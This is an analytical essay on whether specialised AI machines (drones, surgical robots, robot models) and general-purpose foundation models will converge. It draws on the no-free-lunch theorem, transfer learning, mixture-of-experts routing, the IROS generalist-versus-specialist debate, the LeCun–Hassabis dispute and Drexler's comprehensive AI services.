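# Purpose-built and general-purpose AI machines, and whether they will converge

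## The question, the terms and the argument from purpose

Most working machines that contain artificial intelligence (AI) do one job. A self-guiding attack drone flies to an area, finds a target in its camera image and dives into it, but it cannot give first aid to a wounded soldier. A surgical robot moves instruments inside a patient while a surgeon steers them from a console, but it cannot find its way to the next operating theatre. A driverless taxi crosses a city at night among cyclists and roadworks, but it cannot carry the passenger's suitcase up the steps.

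Different companies build these machines, for different buyers and under different laws. Engineers, economists and investors disagree about whether the machines will stay separate or merge into one general machine with something like a human's range of abilities. The answer depends partly on technology and partly on money, since many machines that engineers could build have no buyer.

### Terms

A purpose-built system, or specialist, is a machine or model designed, trained and sold for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose system, or generalist, is intended to do many unrelated tasks without a redesign for each. Writers draw the line in different places. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* sets a fairly low bar for general intelligence: a machine should solve different kinds of problems without programming specific to each field. Some roboticists reserve the word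 "generalist" for a robot that can do everything a human can. General models already on sale meet the lower bar, but nobody has built a robot that meets the higher one.

A foundation model is a large model that its makers train once on broad data and they or others then adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. A model's embodiment is the particular body, sensors and motors it controls. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels.

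The leading method in current robot research combines these pieces. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, describes it. Researchers start with a general model that takes in images and text and outputs text. They fine-tune it, mostly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, until it outputs movements, expressed as joint angles, gripper commands or a target position for the hand. The result is a vision-language-action model. This is a kind of robot policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A person can then type an instruction about a red ball and a blue bin, and no engineer has to write code for that task.

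### Four meanings of convergence

People who predict that AI machines will converge may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Convergence in body means that one physical design, usually human-shaped, replaces many specialised ones. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, already works in logistics and manufacturing for customers such as Amazon and Schaeffler, according to Response.jp's *テスラ・Agility・PIなど、ヒューマノイド開発企業が AI 設計思想を議論…GTC 2026* (2026), an account of a panel at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia. A warehouse would be an example of convergence in body if Digits replaced its conveyors, forklifts and packing machines, but not if a few Digits worked alongside them.

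Convergence in model means that machines of different shapes run on the same trained model, or on close descendants of it. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla told the panel that his company wants to run its cars and its humanoid, Optimus, on a single model that takes in video from several cameras and outputs actions in real time. Skild AI, a robotics company, aims to build one "brain" for many kinds of body.

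In convergence by assembly, engineers join separate specialists into one system that behaves as a generalist. Hexagon Robotics does this with several models and a layer of software that coordinates them.

Convergence in the market means general machines take most of the sales or the work while specialized machines survive in niches. Smartphones did this to pocket cameras, music players and car navigation units, though photographers who need a long lens still buy a camera.

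Models, bodies and markets can each converge without the others. Suppose a company trains one model and installs it in both a car and a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The model has converged but the bodies have not, since the car still cannot pick up a screw and the arm still cannot travel. Bodies can also converge without models. ChinaTalk found that universities and AI laboratories are the main customers of Chinese robot makers, so two rival teams may well own identical humanoids and run unrelated models on them. The number of humanoids sold is therefore evidence about bodies and markets, but hardly at all about models. A model that works in ten bodies may also have no effect on sales. One roboticist told ChinaTalk that even a finished general robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact on the world, though that is one person's guess.

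### The argument from purpose

Several writers have argued that no merger is coming, or at least none that ends in a human-like mind, and they start from what machines are for. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Makers build machines for ends of their own, such as profit, military advantage or better surgery.
2. The end fixes the body of the machine, the data that its makers collect for it and the measure by which they count it a success.
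3. Ends differ, so bodies, data and measures differ as well.
4. Therefore the machines, however many there are and however good they get, do not add up to a human-like mind.

Step 4 does not follow from the first three, because somebody could want generality for its own sake. The argument also needs the premise that nobody has a good enough reason to build a human-like machine. Its defenders differ mostly in how they fill this gap.

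The mildest version of the argument from purpose is advice about tools. Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, written when he was director of research at Google, describes computers as tools that people design to fit niches, within social arrangements that people also design. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine cleverer than any person would design still cleverer ones and leave humans far behind. Norvig objects that this idea treats intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He once spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubts that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. He also argues that no amount of computing power can solve some problems. These are limits on what a general machine could achieve, but they give no reason to think that nobody will build one, since a tool that fits one niche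 may also fit the next.

*Sorry, Fanboys, There Will Be No Rise of the Machines*, an undated essay by De Goes against the fear of a machine uprising, bases most of its conclusion on a definition. De Goes defines intelligence as how well an agent accomplishes its purpose with the information it has, under the conditions its designers intended. General intelligence is how much those conditions can vary before the agent fails. A chess program that beats many opponents in many situations therefore has general intelligence with respect to chess, and no single scale ranks it against a human or a slug. In this account, the purpose of humans is to replicate their genes, so a machine would be comparable to a human only if somebody designed it to replicate "genes" of its own in the environment in which humans evolved. De Goes thinks that would be a colossal undertaking with no commercial value. He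 also sees little reason to copy a human brain, because brains designed for specific purposes will be much better at those purposes.

The missing premise treats human motives and a human's range of skills as the same thing. A family that wants a machine to cook, clean and lift a grandfather out of bed wants a human's range of skills. It does not want a gene replicator, and human motives would be a defect in the product. De Goes has good reasons to doubt that anyone will sell machines with human motives, but those reasons do not apply to machines with a human's range of skills. Machines and humans can also be compared when their purposes differ. An insurer can compare a driverless taxi's crashes per mile with a human driver's without considering anyone's genes. As for commercial value, companies now openly pursue breadth. Elluswamy presented Tesla's plan under the name "Physical AGI" (artificial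 general intelligence). These companies may fail or find few customers, but it is no longer true that nobody has this aim.

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the Edinburgh computer scientist Bundy (2017) argues from the record of AI systems built so far. He follows the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who modelled intelligence as a space with many dimensions. AI systems occupy points in that space unlike those of any animal, with very high skill in a very narrow area and none elsewhere. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, the car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors that won a contest for driverless vehicles in 2007, could only drive. IBM's Watson won a television quiz, and the company then began building versions for healthcare, publishing and talking toys, each as narrow as the original.

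Bundy considers joining narrow systems together with a "Big Switch" that would send each task to the right one. He reports that researchers generally think this inadequate because it would not integrate many mental processes, as people routinely do. He expects a coalition of narrow systems with humans in charge, who assign the work, notice when a system can't handle a task and deal with unusual cases themselves. The long-run result would be a "zoo" of diverse machines. To explain the economics, he borrows a comparison from Maggie Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. People understand how birds fly and could build ever closer imitations at ever higher cost, but aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders already get them into the air. Eric Drexler's later theory of AI services resembles Bundy's view. In discussing it, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) remarks that there is no reason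 to write one AI that both translates and plays Go.

That description fitted the famous machines of 2016 but not the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable produced a working operating system in eight days, and Mythos accurately modelled 28 of the 34 protein shells for gene therapy that it attempted. Both claims come from Anthropic, but even if they are heavily exaggerated, the model is skilled in more than one area. Bundy also predicted, more accurately, that the areas of skill would widen and the areas of "dumbness" would narrow without disappearing. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calling the model "jagged AGI".

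Berkowitz (2017), in *Multiple, not multipurpose*, accepts most of the premises but forecasts the opposite outcome, that the two kinds of machine will converge. He observes that nothing about a self-driving car is human and that the voice assistants Siri and Alexa are human only on the surface. But he expects researchers to arrive at a general machine by building many single-purpose AIs that later integrate. For example, one group works on computer vision and another on AI for shops, and over time their work combines into something that may turn out human-like. He points out that a person is not a single entity either, since the brain, the reflexes and the microbes in the body can all act independently.

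Berkowitz also supplies the best evidence against his own view. He recalls that early computer researchers dreamed of one machine that would do everything, but people's homes filled up with separate special-purpose computers. He thinks AI will most likely go the same way. Perhaps he means that the products will stay separate for a long time while something underneath them merges, but he names no mechanism for the merger. Without one, a vision system next to a shop system is still two systems, and the objection to the Big Switch applies in full.

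### Three weak points

The computers in those homes have more in common than their appearance suggests, and Turing (1950) explains why in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considers discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. If *s* is the present state and *i* is the input, one table gives the next state, *s′ = f(s, i)*, and a second table gives the output in each state. His example is a wheel with three positions that moves to the next position every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one position. Anyone who has the tables can predict what the wheel and the lamp will do. A digital computer can store the tables and look up their entries, so it can imitate the wheel. It can imitate any other discrete-state machine in the same way, if it has enough storage and runs fast enough. Turing called such computers universal and concluded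 that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each computing process.

Makers therefore do not have to build different computers for different purposes. But the universal machine needs a new program for each machine it imitates, so every task could still have its own specialist program, even on universal hardware. Whether one trained model can replace many programs is a question about learning, and the 1950 result has no bearing on it. A universal machine also needs enough storage for whatever it imitates. Turing measures a machine's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of its number of states, which gives about 1.6 for the three-state wheel and about 165,000 for the Manchester computer of his day. Capacities add, so a computer that imitates two machines at once needs at least the sum of their capacities.

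His result also applies only to computing. He drew a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. A computer with the right program could imitate the taxi's control system state by state, but it could not carry a passenger.

Another weak point is that the maker's purpose shapes a machine only until it is sold, after which the buyer has purposes of his own. Berkowitz notes that factories use one robot arm for different jobs by changing its hand, and armed forces now use language models that began as chat assistants. Product law tries to reconcile the maker's purpose with the buyer's through the notion of intended purpose, the use for which a maker offers a product. Robot research depends on this kind of reuse, because researchers make robot policies by fine-tuning general models that learned from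 images and text their makers had collected for other uses.

Anthropic reported a stronger case in November 2026. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time. Hindustan Times gives 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced. According to ChinaTalk, the new score is far above those of many specialist robot models. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by thezvi, says that the gains in robot control extend to tasks the model was never explicitly trained on. The word "explicitly" leaves room for indirect training, and Anthropic probably had robots in mind, since it wants its models to be useful in laboratories. Still, step 2 of the argument holds that the end fixes the data, and here a model with very broad training beat many models trained specifically for the job.

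The premise about data holds up better when the data are physical. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told an audience in June that the data behind current models of images and text amount to roughly 100,000 years of physical experience, according to the abstract in ICRA's *Plenary Sessions* (2026), but robot manipulation is short of data. The internet has no large stock of gripper recordings, so someone who wants them has to pay for them. Maniformer, a Chinese company, pays people about 12 US dollars for each usable hour of housework with its grippers, and it told ChinaTalk that it has collected more than a million hours of real-world data. A million hours is about 114 years, or roughly a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

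The argument also assumes that a narrow purpose needs only narrow ability, but driving is a counterexample. O'Reilly says a self-driving car must combine pattern recognition, reasoning, planning and memory. Its purpose is simple to state, but it must handle whatever people do in the street, such as a policeman waving traffic through a red light or a child running after a ball. De Goes defines generality as tolerance of varied conditions, and by that definition a good self-driving taxi needs a great deal of it. Bundy mentions a self-driving car that crashed in a situation its designers had not anticipated. He takes the crash as a sign of how narrow such machines are, but it would also give a taxi company a reason to buy a broader model. That breadth has limits, since driving doesn't teach a car to perform surgery, and only experiments can show how much the skills for one job help with another.

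The argument from purpose holds up best for the measure of success, one of the three things that a machine's purpose was supposed to determine. According to Response.jp, Deepak Pathak of Skild AI told the panel that where robots are put to work depends on how much failure each use can tolerate. A model that fails at a third of its tasks can top a benchmark, but no hospital would use it in surgery. This partly explains why many of the robots now at work are still specialists, which panelists at the Stanford Robotics Center attributed to designing them for narrow tasks and controlled surroundings.

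### The debate at IROS and the space of tasks

At IROS 2026, one of the largest robotics conferences, roboticists publicly debated whether robots should be generalists or specialists. The conference took place in Pittsburgh, from 27 September to 1 October according to PaXini (2026), an exhibitor. The moderators, Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon, defined a generalist as a robot that can do everything humans can do, and a specialist as one that performs specific tasks reliably and fast. They noted that specialists already work in factories and warehouses, while generalists have not yet arrived. Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued for generalists. Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda, Yu Sun and Matthew Mason argued for specialists.

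In *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, a write-up of his three-minute remarks, Mason (2026) asks the reader to imagine the space of all tasks that anyone might ask a robot to do. Each robot covers a region of that space. A welding robot or an order-packing robot covers a small region, while a true generalist would cover one as large as a human's. Animals also cover regions. The octopus's partly overlaps with the human's, but as far as he can tell, the ant's does not overlap with it at all. Wanting all robots to be generalists means wanting only the largest region to remain, which he compares to wanting all animals to be humans. Evolution has fitted different species to different niches, and he concludes by analogy that some robots should be generalists but not all, in a mix that depends on the application.

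This is a clearer picture of scope than any single scale of intelligence, and it has room for a generalist, unlike Bundy's scatter of narrow points. The analogy with species is weaker. Apart from rare transfers of genes, mostly among microbes, evolution does not copy skills from one species to another. An octopus passes its grip only to its descendants. Engineers, however, routinely copy skills by loading a trained model into a second machine for almost nothing, and some pool data from many robot bodies so that each improves the others. Hexagon told the panel in March that companies will compete partly on learning shared across a fleet of robots. Where copying is cheap, a robot's region can grow without any of the evolutionary history that separates ants from people, so the variety of animals is poor evidence about the future variety of robots.

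Species also persist by reproducing, whereas a robot model persists because people keep buying it. Buyers consider speed, reliability and price, but a region in the picture shows only which tasks a robot can do. It omits speed and reliability even though the moderators used them to define a specialist. If a humanoid's region grew to cover all of the welding robot's, a car factory might still keep the welding robot because it welds faster.

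Mason closed by recalling that Copernicus moved humans out of the centre of the universe, and warned roboticists against putting the human shape back at the centre of their field. But Copernicus was right because of how the planets move, and a less human-centred view is not always correct. Mason's kitchen example is stronger. The cook is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are the specialists. The cook could wash every plate by hand but still pays for a dishwasher. A family with a humanoid in the kitchen might well keep the dishwasher too.

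## What learning theory says about generalists and specialists

The "no free lunch" theorem proves much less than the claim that learning many jobs always reduces skill at each of them. Some computer scientists think the dishwasher's advantage over a humanoid reflects something close to such a law, and this is the theorem they cite most often.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search. A search problem assigns a value to every point in a finite set. A search algorithm examines the points one at a time, never the same one twice, and may choose each new point in light of the values it has found so far. Its score depends only on those values, so running time doesn't count. Under these rules, any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For algorithms *a* and *b*,

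Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Both sums run over every possible problem *f*. The algorithm examines *m* points, and *d* is any particular sequence of values. *P* is the probability that the algorithm finds that sequence. If the algorithm involves no chance, *P* is either 1 or 0, and each sum counts the problems on which the algorithm finds *d*.

Three boxes are enough to check this. Boxes A, B and C each hold a coin (1) or nothing (0), which makes eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right and another from right to left. Each wants to find a coin in as few openings as possible.

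| A, B, C | Boxes opened, left to right | Boxes opened, right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no coin | no coin |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the seven arrangements with at least one coin, each searcher opens 11 boxes, or about 1.57 per search. The formula also holds for single sequences. Each searcher finds an empty box and then a coin in two arrangements (010 and 011 when searching from the left, 010 and 110 from the right). A rule that chose the second box based on what was in the first would do no better. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of looks for any algorithm as (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of points and n the number of hits. One coin in three boxes therefore takes 4/2 = 2 looks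 on average, which matches the average of the 3, 2 and 1 in the table.

The same thing happens in learning. Suppose someone opens A and B, finds a coin in each and has to predict whether C holds one too. The only arrangements left are 110 and 111, and if all arrangements are equally likely, any prediction is right half the time.

Scientists usually compare methods on data held back from training and keep the one that did best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes from the theorems that a scientist who kept the worst method would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems. Nobody chooses the worst method, so scientists evidently already assume that some problems occur more often than others.

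### Why the theorem does not settle the question

Suppose whoever fills the boxes always starts from the right. Then only 000, 001, 011 and 111 can occur. The right-to-left searcher finds a coin on the first look whenever there is one, while the left-to-right searcher needs two looks on average.

Igel and Toussaint state that the tie holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the points of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. The boxes filled from the right don't meet this condition, because moving the coin in 001 to the middle gives 010, which cannot occur. Of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements of three boxes, only 15 meet it, and the share soon becomes tiny as the numbers of points and values increase. A set also fails the condition whenever neighbouring points can't differ by the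 full range of values. Many physical problems have this restriction, since a gripper that moves by a millimetre usually meets much the same conditions.

The existence of structure in problems doesn't by itself favor generalists. Wolpert and Macready point out that it doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because somebody has to know the structure and build it into the method. An algorithm's expected performance is its performance on each problem, weighted by the probability of meeting that problem and summed over all problems. A good algorithm therefore performs well on the problems that are likely to come up. A welding controller and a general model can both do this, and the theorem doesn't take into account how broad either one is. Which approach works better depends on how much the problems people care about have in common.

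*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real-world learning problems have a lot in common. It measures the complexity of data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Random strings rarely have short programs. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least *k* bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in a million for 21 bits. Labels in real datasets can often be compressed far more than this. For example, a million yes/no labels take a million bits to write out, but if a trained classifier takes up 200,000 bits and correcting its mistakes takes another 300,000, the labels fit into half the space. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real tables and image collections in this way, and rejected with extremely high confidence the idea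 that the labels were random.

Researchers fed tables on subjects such as airline delays into networks designed for images, treating each column as a pixel. The networks learned useful rules even though the tables had no spatial layout. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

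Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments of this sort assume a world that favours short programs, and that a theorem about worlds without that assumption remains true. His objection also applies to Goldblum and colleagues, although they have at least measured what they assume. A more serious limit is that the image networks learned each table separately, so they shared a method of learning but not a trained model. A company could likewise use one kind of network for both proteins and laundry but still train a separate one for each.

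### How tasks help or harm each other

The case for training two models comes from negative transfer, in which training on one task worsens performance on another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, attribute it to tasks competing for the model's limited capacity or having conflicting gradients. A gradient is the slope of the error as a weight changes. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and gradients conflict when that direction differs between tasks.

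Suppose a robot has a single weight, *w*, which sets how hard its gripper squeezes. Jars need a force of 5 and eggs a force of 1. The error is (w − 5)² for jars and (w − 1)² for eggs.

1. Training starts at w = 2, where the jar error is 9 and the egg error is 1.
2. The jar gradient, 2(w − 5), is −6, which pushes the weight up. The egg gradient, 2(w − 1), is +2, which pushes it down.
3. The gradients add up to −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 2.4.
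4. The jar error falls to 6.76, but the egg error nearly doubles, to 1.96. The total has fallen from 10 to 8.72, so training continues in this direction.
5. The gradients cancel at w = 3, where each error is 4. The robot now drops jars and breaks eggs.

Two separate grippers would each have reached an error of zero, and so would one gripper with a second weight, *v*, that applies only to jars. With w = 1 and v = 4, it squeezes eggs with a force of 1 and jars with a force of 5. The original gripper's error came from using a single weight for both tasks. A larger model that can tell its tasks apart can avoid such conflicts, though training doesn't always achieve this.

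In positive transfer, training on one task improves performance on another. Suppose the robot must also grip bottles, which need a force of 4.8, and has a single bottle recording, in which a faulty sensor shows 3. If it trains on that recording alone, it settles at 3, and its true error is (3 − 4.8)² = 3.24. If it also trains on 99 accurate jar recordings, which show 5, it settles at the average, 4.98, and the error drops to 0.0324, a hundredth of what it was. The error drops because the force for jars is much closer to the correct force for bottles than the faulty reading is. With thousands of good bottle recordings, however, the robot would be more accurate if it trained on those alone. The same two tasks can therefore help or harm each other depending on how much data there is. Sharing is most attractive where data are scarce, as they are in robot manipulation, which is one reason some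 groups pool recordings from many robot bodies.

### One model with many parts

Engineers can also build the separation into the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. For each fragment of text or image, the router scores every expert and sends the fragment to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, the model stores 64 sets of expert weights but uses only about 3% of them for each fragment. In the gripper example, eggs could go to an expert with w = 1 and jars to an expert with w = 5. Each recording would then adjust only the expert that handled it, so the two gradients would change different weights.

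Goldfeder and colleagues regard routing as an acknowledgement that uniformly shared weights have limits, and say that mixture-of-experts models perform best by specialising internally. Even if they are right, such a model is still one model for most purposes. The router and the experts learn together in one training run and share the model's other layers, and an expert is of little use on its own. An expert also need not match any job that a person would recognise, because the router typically directs fragments of words rather than whole tasks. Bundy's Big Switch, by contrast, would have sent whole tasks to finished, separately built systems. A company that used one mixture-of-experts model for both proteins and laundry would have a single model to train, update and sell.

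### The bitter lesson

People who expect generalists to win often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. This counts against writing rules about edges and corners into a vision system, but it doesn't determine how many jobs a model should do. A chess program that learns by playing millions of games against itself follows Sutton's advice, yet it can only play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson on these grounds. They expect that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still gain from specializing in proteins.

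The lesson does help generalists indirectly. When hand-built knowledge mattered most, each field needed its own methods, so systems from different fields had little in common that could be merged. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks replaced specialised methods for images and text, and how transformers, the network design behind today's language models, can now handle both. Once two jobs use the same design, it is fairly ordinary to try training one system to do both.

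### The case for specialising

Goldfeder and his co-authors, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, want the field to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its goal. They take five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
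4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, which points towards self-supervised learning and world models.

Self-supervised learning means learning from the structure of unlabelled data, for instance by predicting a hidden part of an image. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action. LeCun has a stake in the fifth position. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that hopes to develop world models from video, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026).

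The paper's main example for the first position is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers play far better than he does, so people call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people. In this view, humans seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do. The paper then tests definitions of AGI by whether their goals are feasible, consistent and measurable. Defining AGI as a machine that can do anything computable fails on feasibility, for which the paper cites the no-free-lunch theorem. Defining it as a machine that matches human abilities fails on consistency because, on the paper's account, humans are not general. OpenAI's definition, a machine that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, fails on measurability because the list of tasks keeps growing.

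Their positive argument is that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. They conclude that we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

The argument works against a machine that does everything, which nobody sells or plans. A general household robot might do a thousand tasks. If they had nothing in common, each would get only a thousandth of the training, but some tasks overlap, such as handling jars and handling bottles. The training budget isn't fixed either, since revenue from more customers can pay for more training. Whether that makes the model cheaper is an economic question.

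Goldfeder and colleagues qualify their claim about laundry by allowing that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it recovers specialisation internally, through routing or dedicated submodels. Mixture-of-experts models already route internally. The claim is therefore about the machine's internal structure, and a single product could handle both proteins and laundry without contradicting it. It is also a prediction from theory, as the paper reports no experiment of its own on either task.

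A system with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that they can't do. The proposed measure is how fast a system learns new tasks. This has an advantage over a checklist of skills, which is never complete, because a tester can pick a task that is new to the system. Speed alone is a poor guide to value, though. One system might reach 90% accuracy in a day and never pass 92%, while another takes a month and reaches 99%. The first would suit a shop sorting Christmas returns, but a hospital would wait for the second. The proposal also doesn't define what makes a task useful, as the paper acknowledges.

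Most people would call a machine general if it could quickly learn any useful task, and the authors object partly to that use of the word. They expect a hierarchy of varied models rather than one design for everything. Still, the owner of such a machine could train it once and then adapt copies to work on proteins, do laundry or perform any other task that customers would pay for. The finished products would be specialists that share one underlying model, so the convergence would be in the model.

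### General or universal?

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had argued about the same word a few weeks earlier. LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

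Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. He used "general" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that human brains and foundation models both approximate this. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

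LeCun's answer appears in his paper with Goldfeder, which defines universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. The paper argues that humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which LeCun and Goldfeder doubt is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

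LeCun is right that any brain or computer can handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 yes/no facts needs a table with 2^100 entries, more than 10^30. Most such rules follow no pattern that would shorten the table, so no brain or computer could hold one. But there is no demand for those rules, and the sliver may still include every job that anyone would pay a machine to do. The evidence that real data share simple patterns makes this easier to believe.

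Hassabis's definition is also defensible, but it is too easy to meet. Given endless time and storage, an ordinary laptop can run any learning program and is therefore general in his sense. Knowing that a foundation model is general in this sense doesn't help predict how fast, how cheaply or how well it would learn surgery. Hassabis shows that LeCun's chess example doesn't rule out a general learner, but being able to learn something in principle is very different from being good at it, as LeCun shows. Neither point helps predict which machines people will build.

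Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kahn reports that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, up to the creativity of the best scientists and artists, and called current systems "nowhere near" it. The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples and learning continuously. Both are forms of adaptation, which is what LeCun's group wants to measure. LeCun was harsher about language models, which he said would never reach humanlike intelligence. He argued that they succeed because "language is easy" and that they don't really deal with the physical world. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a simulated two-arm robot, ten months later, is some evidence against that last point, though a simulation is still quite different from a real kitchen.

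### AlphaFold

The best-known specialist in science is AlphaFold, which came from Hassabis's own company. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and no general model in 2021 came close to its accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their archetype of a specialist because its makers designed, trained and evaluated it for that one scientific task and set a new standard of accuracy that year.

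AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can open up a field before generalists reach it, but not that AlphaFold succeeded because it was narrow. To test that, researchers would have to train two models with the same protein data and enough computing power for both, one on proteins alone and the other on proteins and much else. Even AlphaFold uses a general method, since its network relies on attention, which is central to language models.

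Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right about proteins and laundry. Recordings of someone folding shirts contain almost no information about amino acids, so learning one task would help little with the other. A large enough model could keep the two apart and avoid most of the harm, but combining them would improve its accuracy by almost nothing. Proteins and chemistry have more information in common, and proteins and the text of biology papers may too. Which tasks are combined matters more than how many.

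There is less evidence on how the general models of 2025 and 2026 compare with scientific specialists. The work on protein shells that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.2 would have been beyond the general models of 2021, but it doesn't by itself show how Mythos compares with AlphaFold. A fair comparison would have both systems predict the shapes of the same proteins, then check the predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory. It would also matter whether the general model made the predictions itself or ran specialist software. If it ran the software, the specialist would still be making the predictions, and the result would be convergence by assembly. Direct comparisons are easier to find in medicine.

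Biologists also need more than a protein's shape. Someone has to choose the protein, read what other laboratories have found, write the analysis code and plan the next experiment, and AlphaFold does none of this. A general model could take over much of that work even if it never predicts shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

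## Many specialised services or one general agent

A biologist who has AlphaFold could get help with the rest of her work from one general model, or from a different specialised system for each job, with another system to coordinate them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made a book-length case for specialised systems, using a model he called "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS). He was challenging the common assumption that the most advanced AI will be a single agent that rewrites itself to become ever more intelligent. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out.

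### How services could add up to general intelligence

The argument has four steps:

1. AI research consists of tasks such as designing networks, tuning the settings of a training run and building tests. People do these tasks, so if AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over these. By 2019 programs were already searching for better network designs, though people still decided where to search.
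2. This increasingly automated research produces services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, with limited resources and in a limited time. The client may be a person or another program.
3. Building new services is itself a service. If a client wants something that no existing system does, the development services design, test and release one that does. The collection as a whole can then take on any task, although no single system in it can.
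4. Agents are among the products. A client who wants a car that drives itself can have one, but the research doesn't need an agent to drive it forward, still less one that rewrites itself.

Drexler's main example of a service is translation, which shows that a machine can have broad knowledge and still do only one kind of task. A deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would make a system translate better, but each job would still be to turn one text into another. Developers who reward both quality and efficiency would push the system to spend all its computing on the text it is translating.

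He also separates the ability to learn anything from competence at everything. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. A brilliant engineer who took a drug that stopped him from forming new memories would still be brilliant. AI companies routinely separate the two by training a model, freezing it and releasing copies that work without learning. Even a perfect learning algorithm would only make each skill possible, and somebody would still have to supply the data, time and computing power. The disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun came partly from the same distinction.

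Learning can also happen outside the machine that does the work, and a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars that pool their experience. If a thousand cars send their recordings to one training centre, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time, and each car bears a thousandth of the training cost. If engineers correct each new kind of error as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one that makes it.

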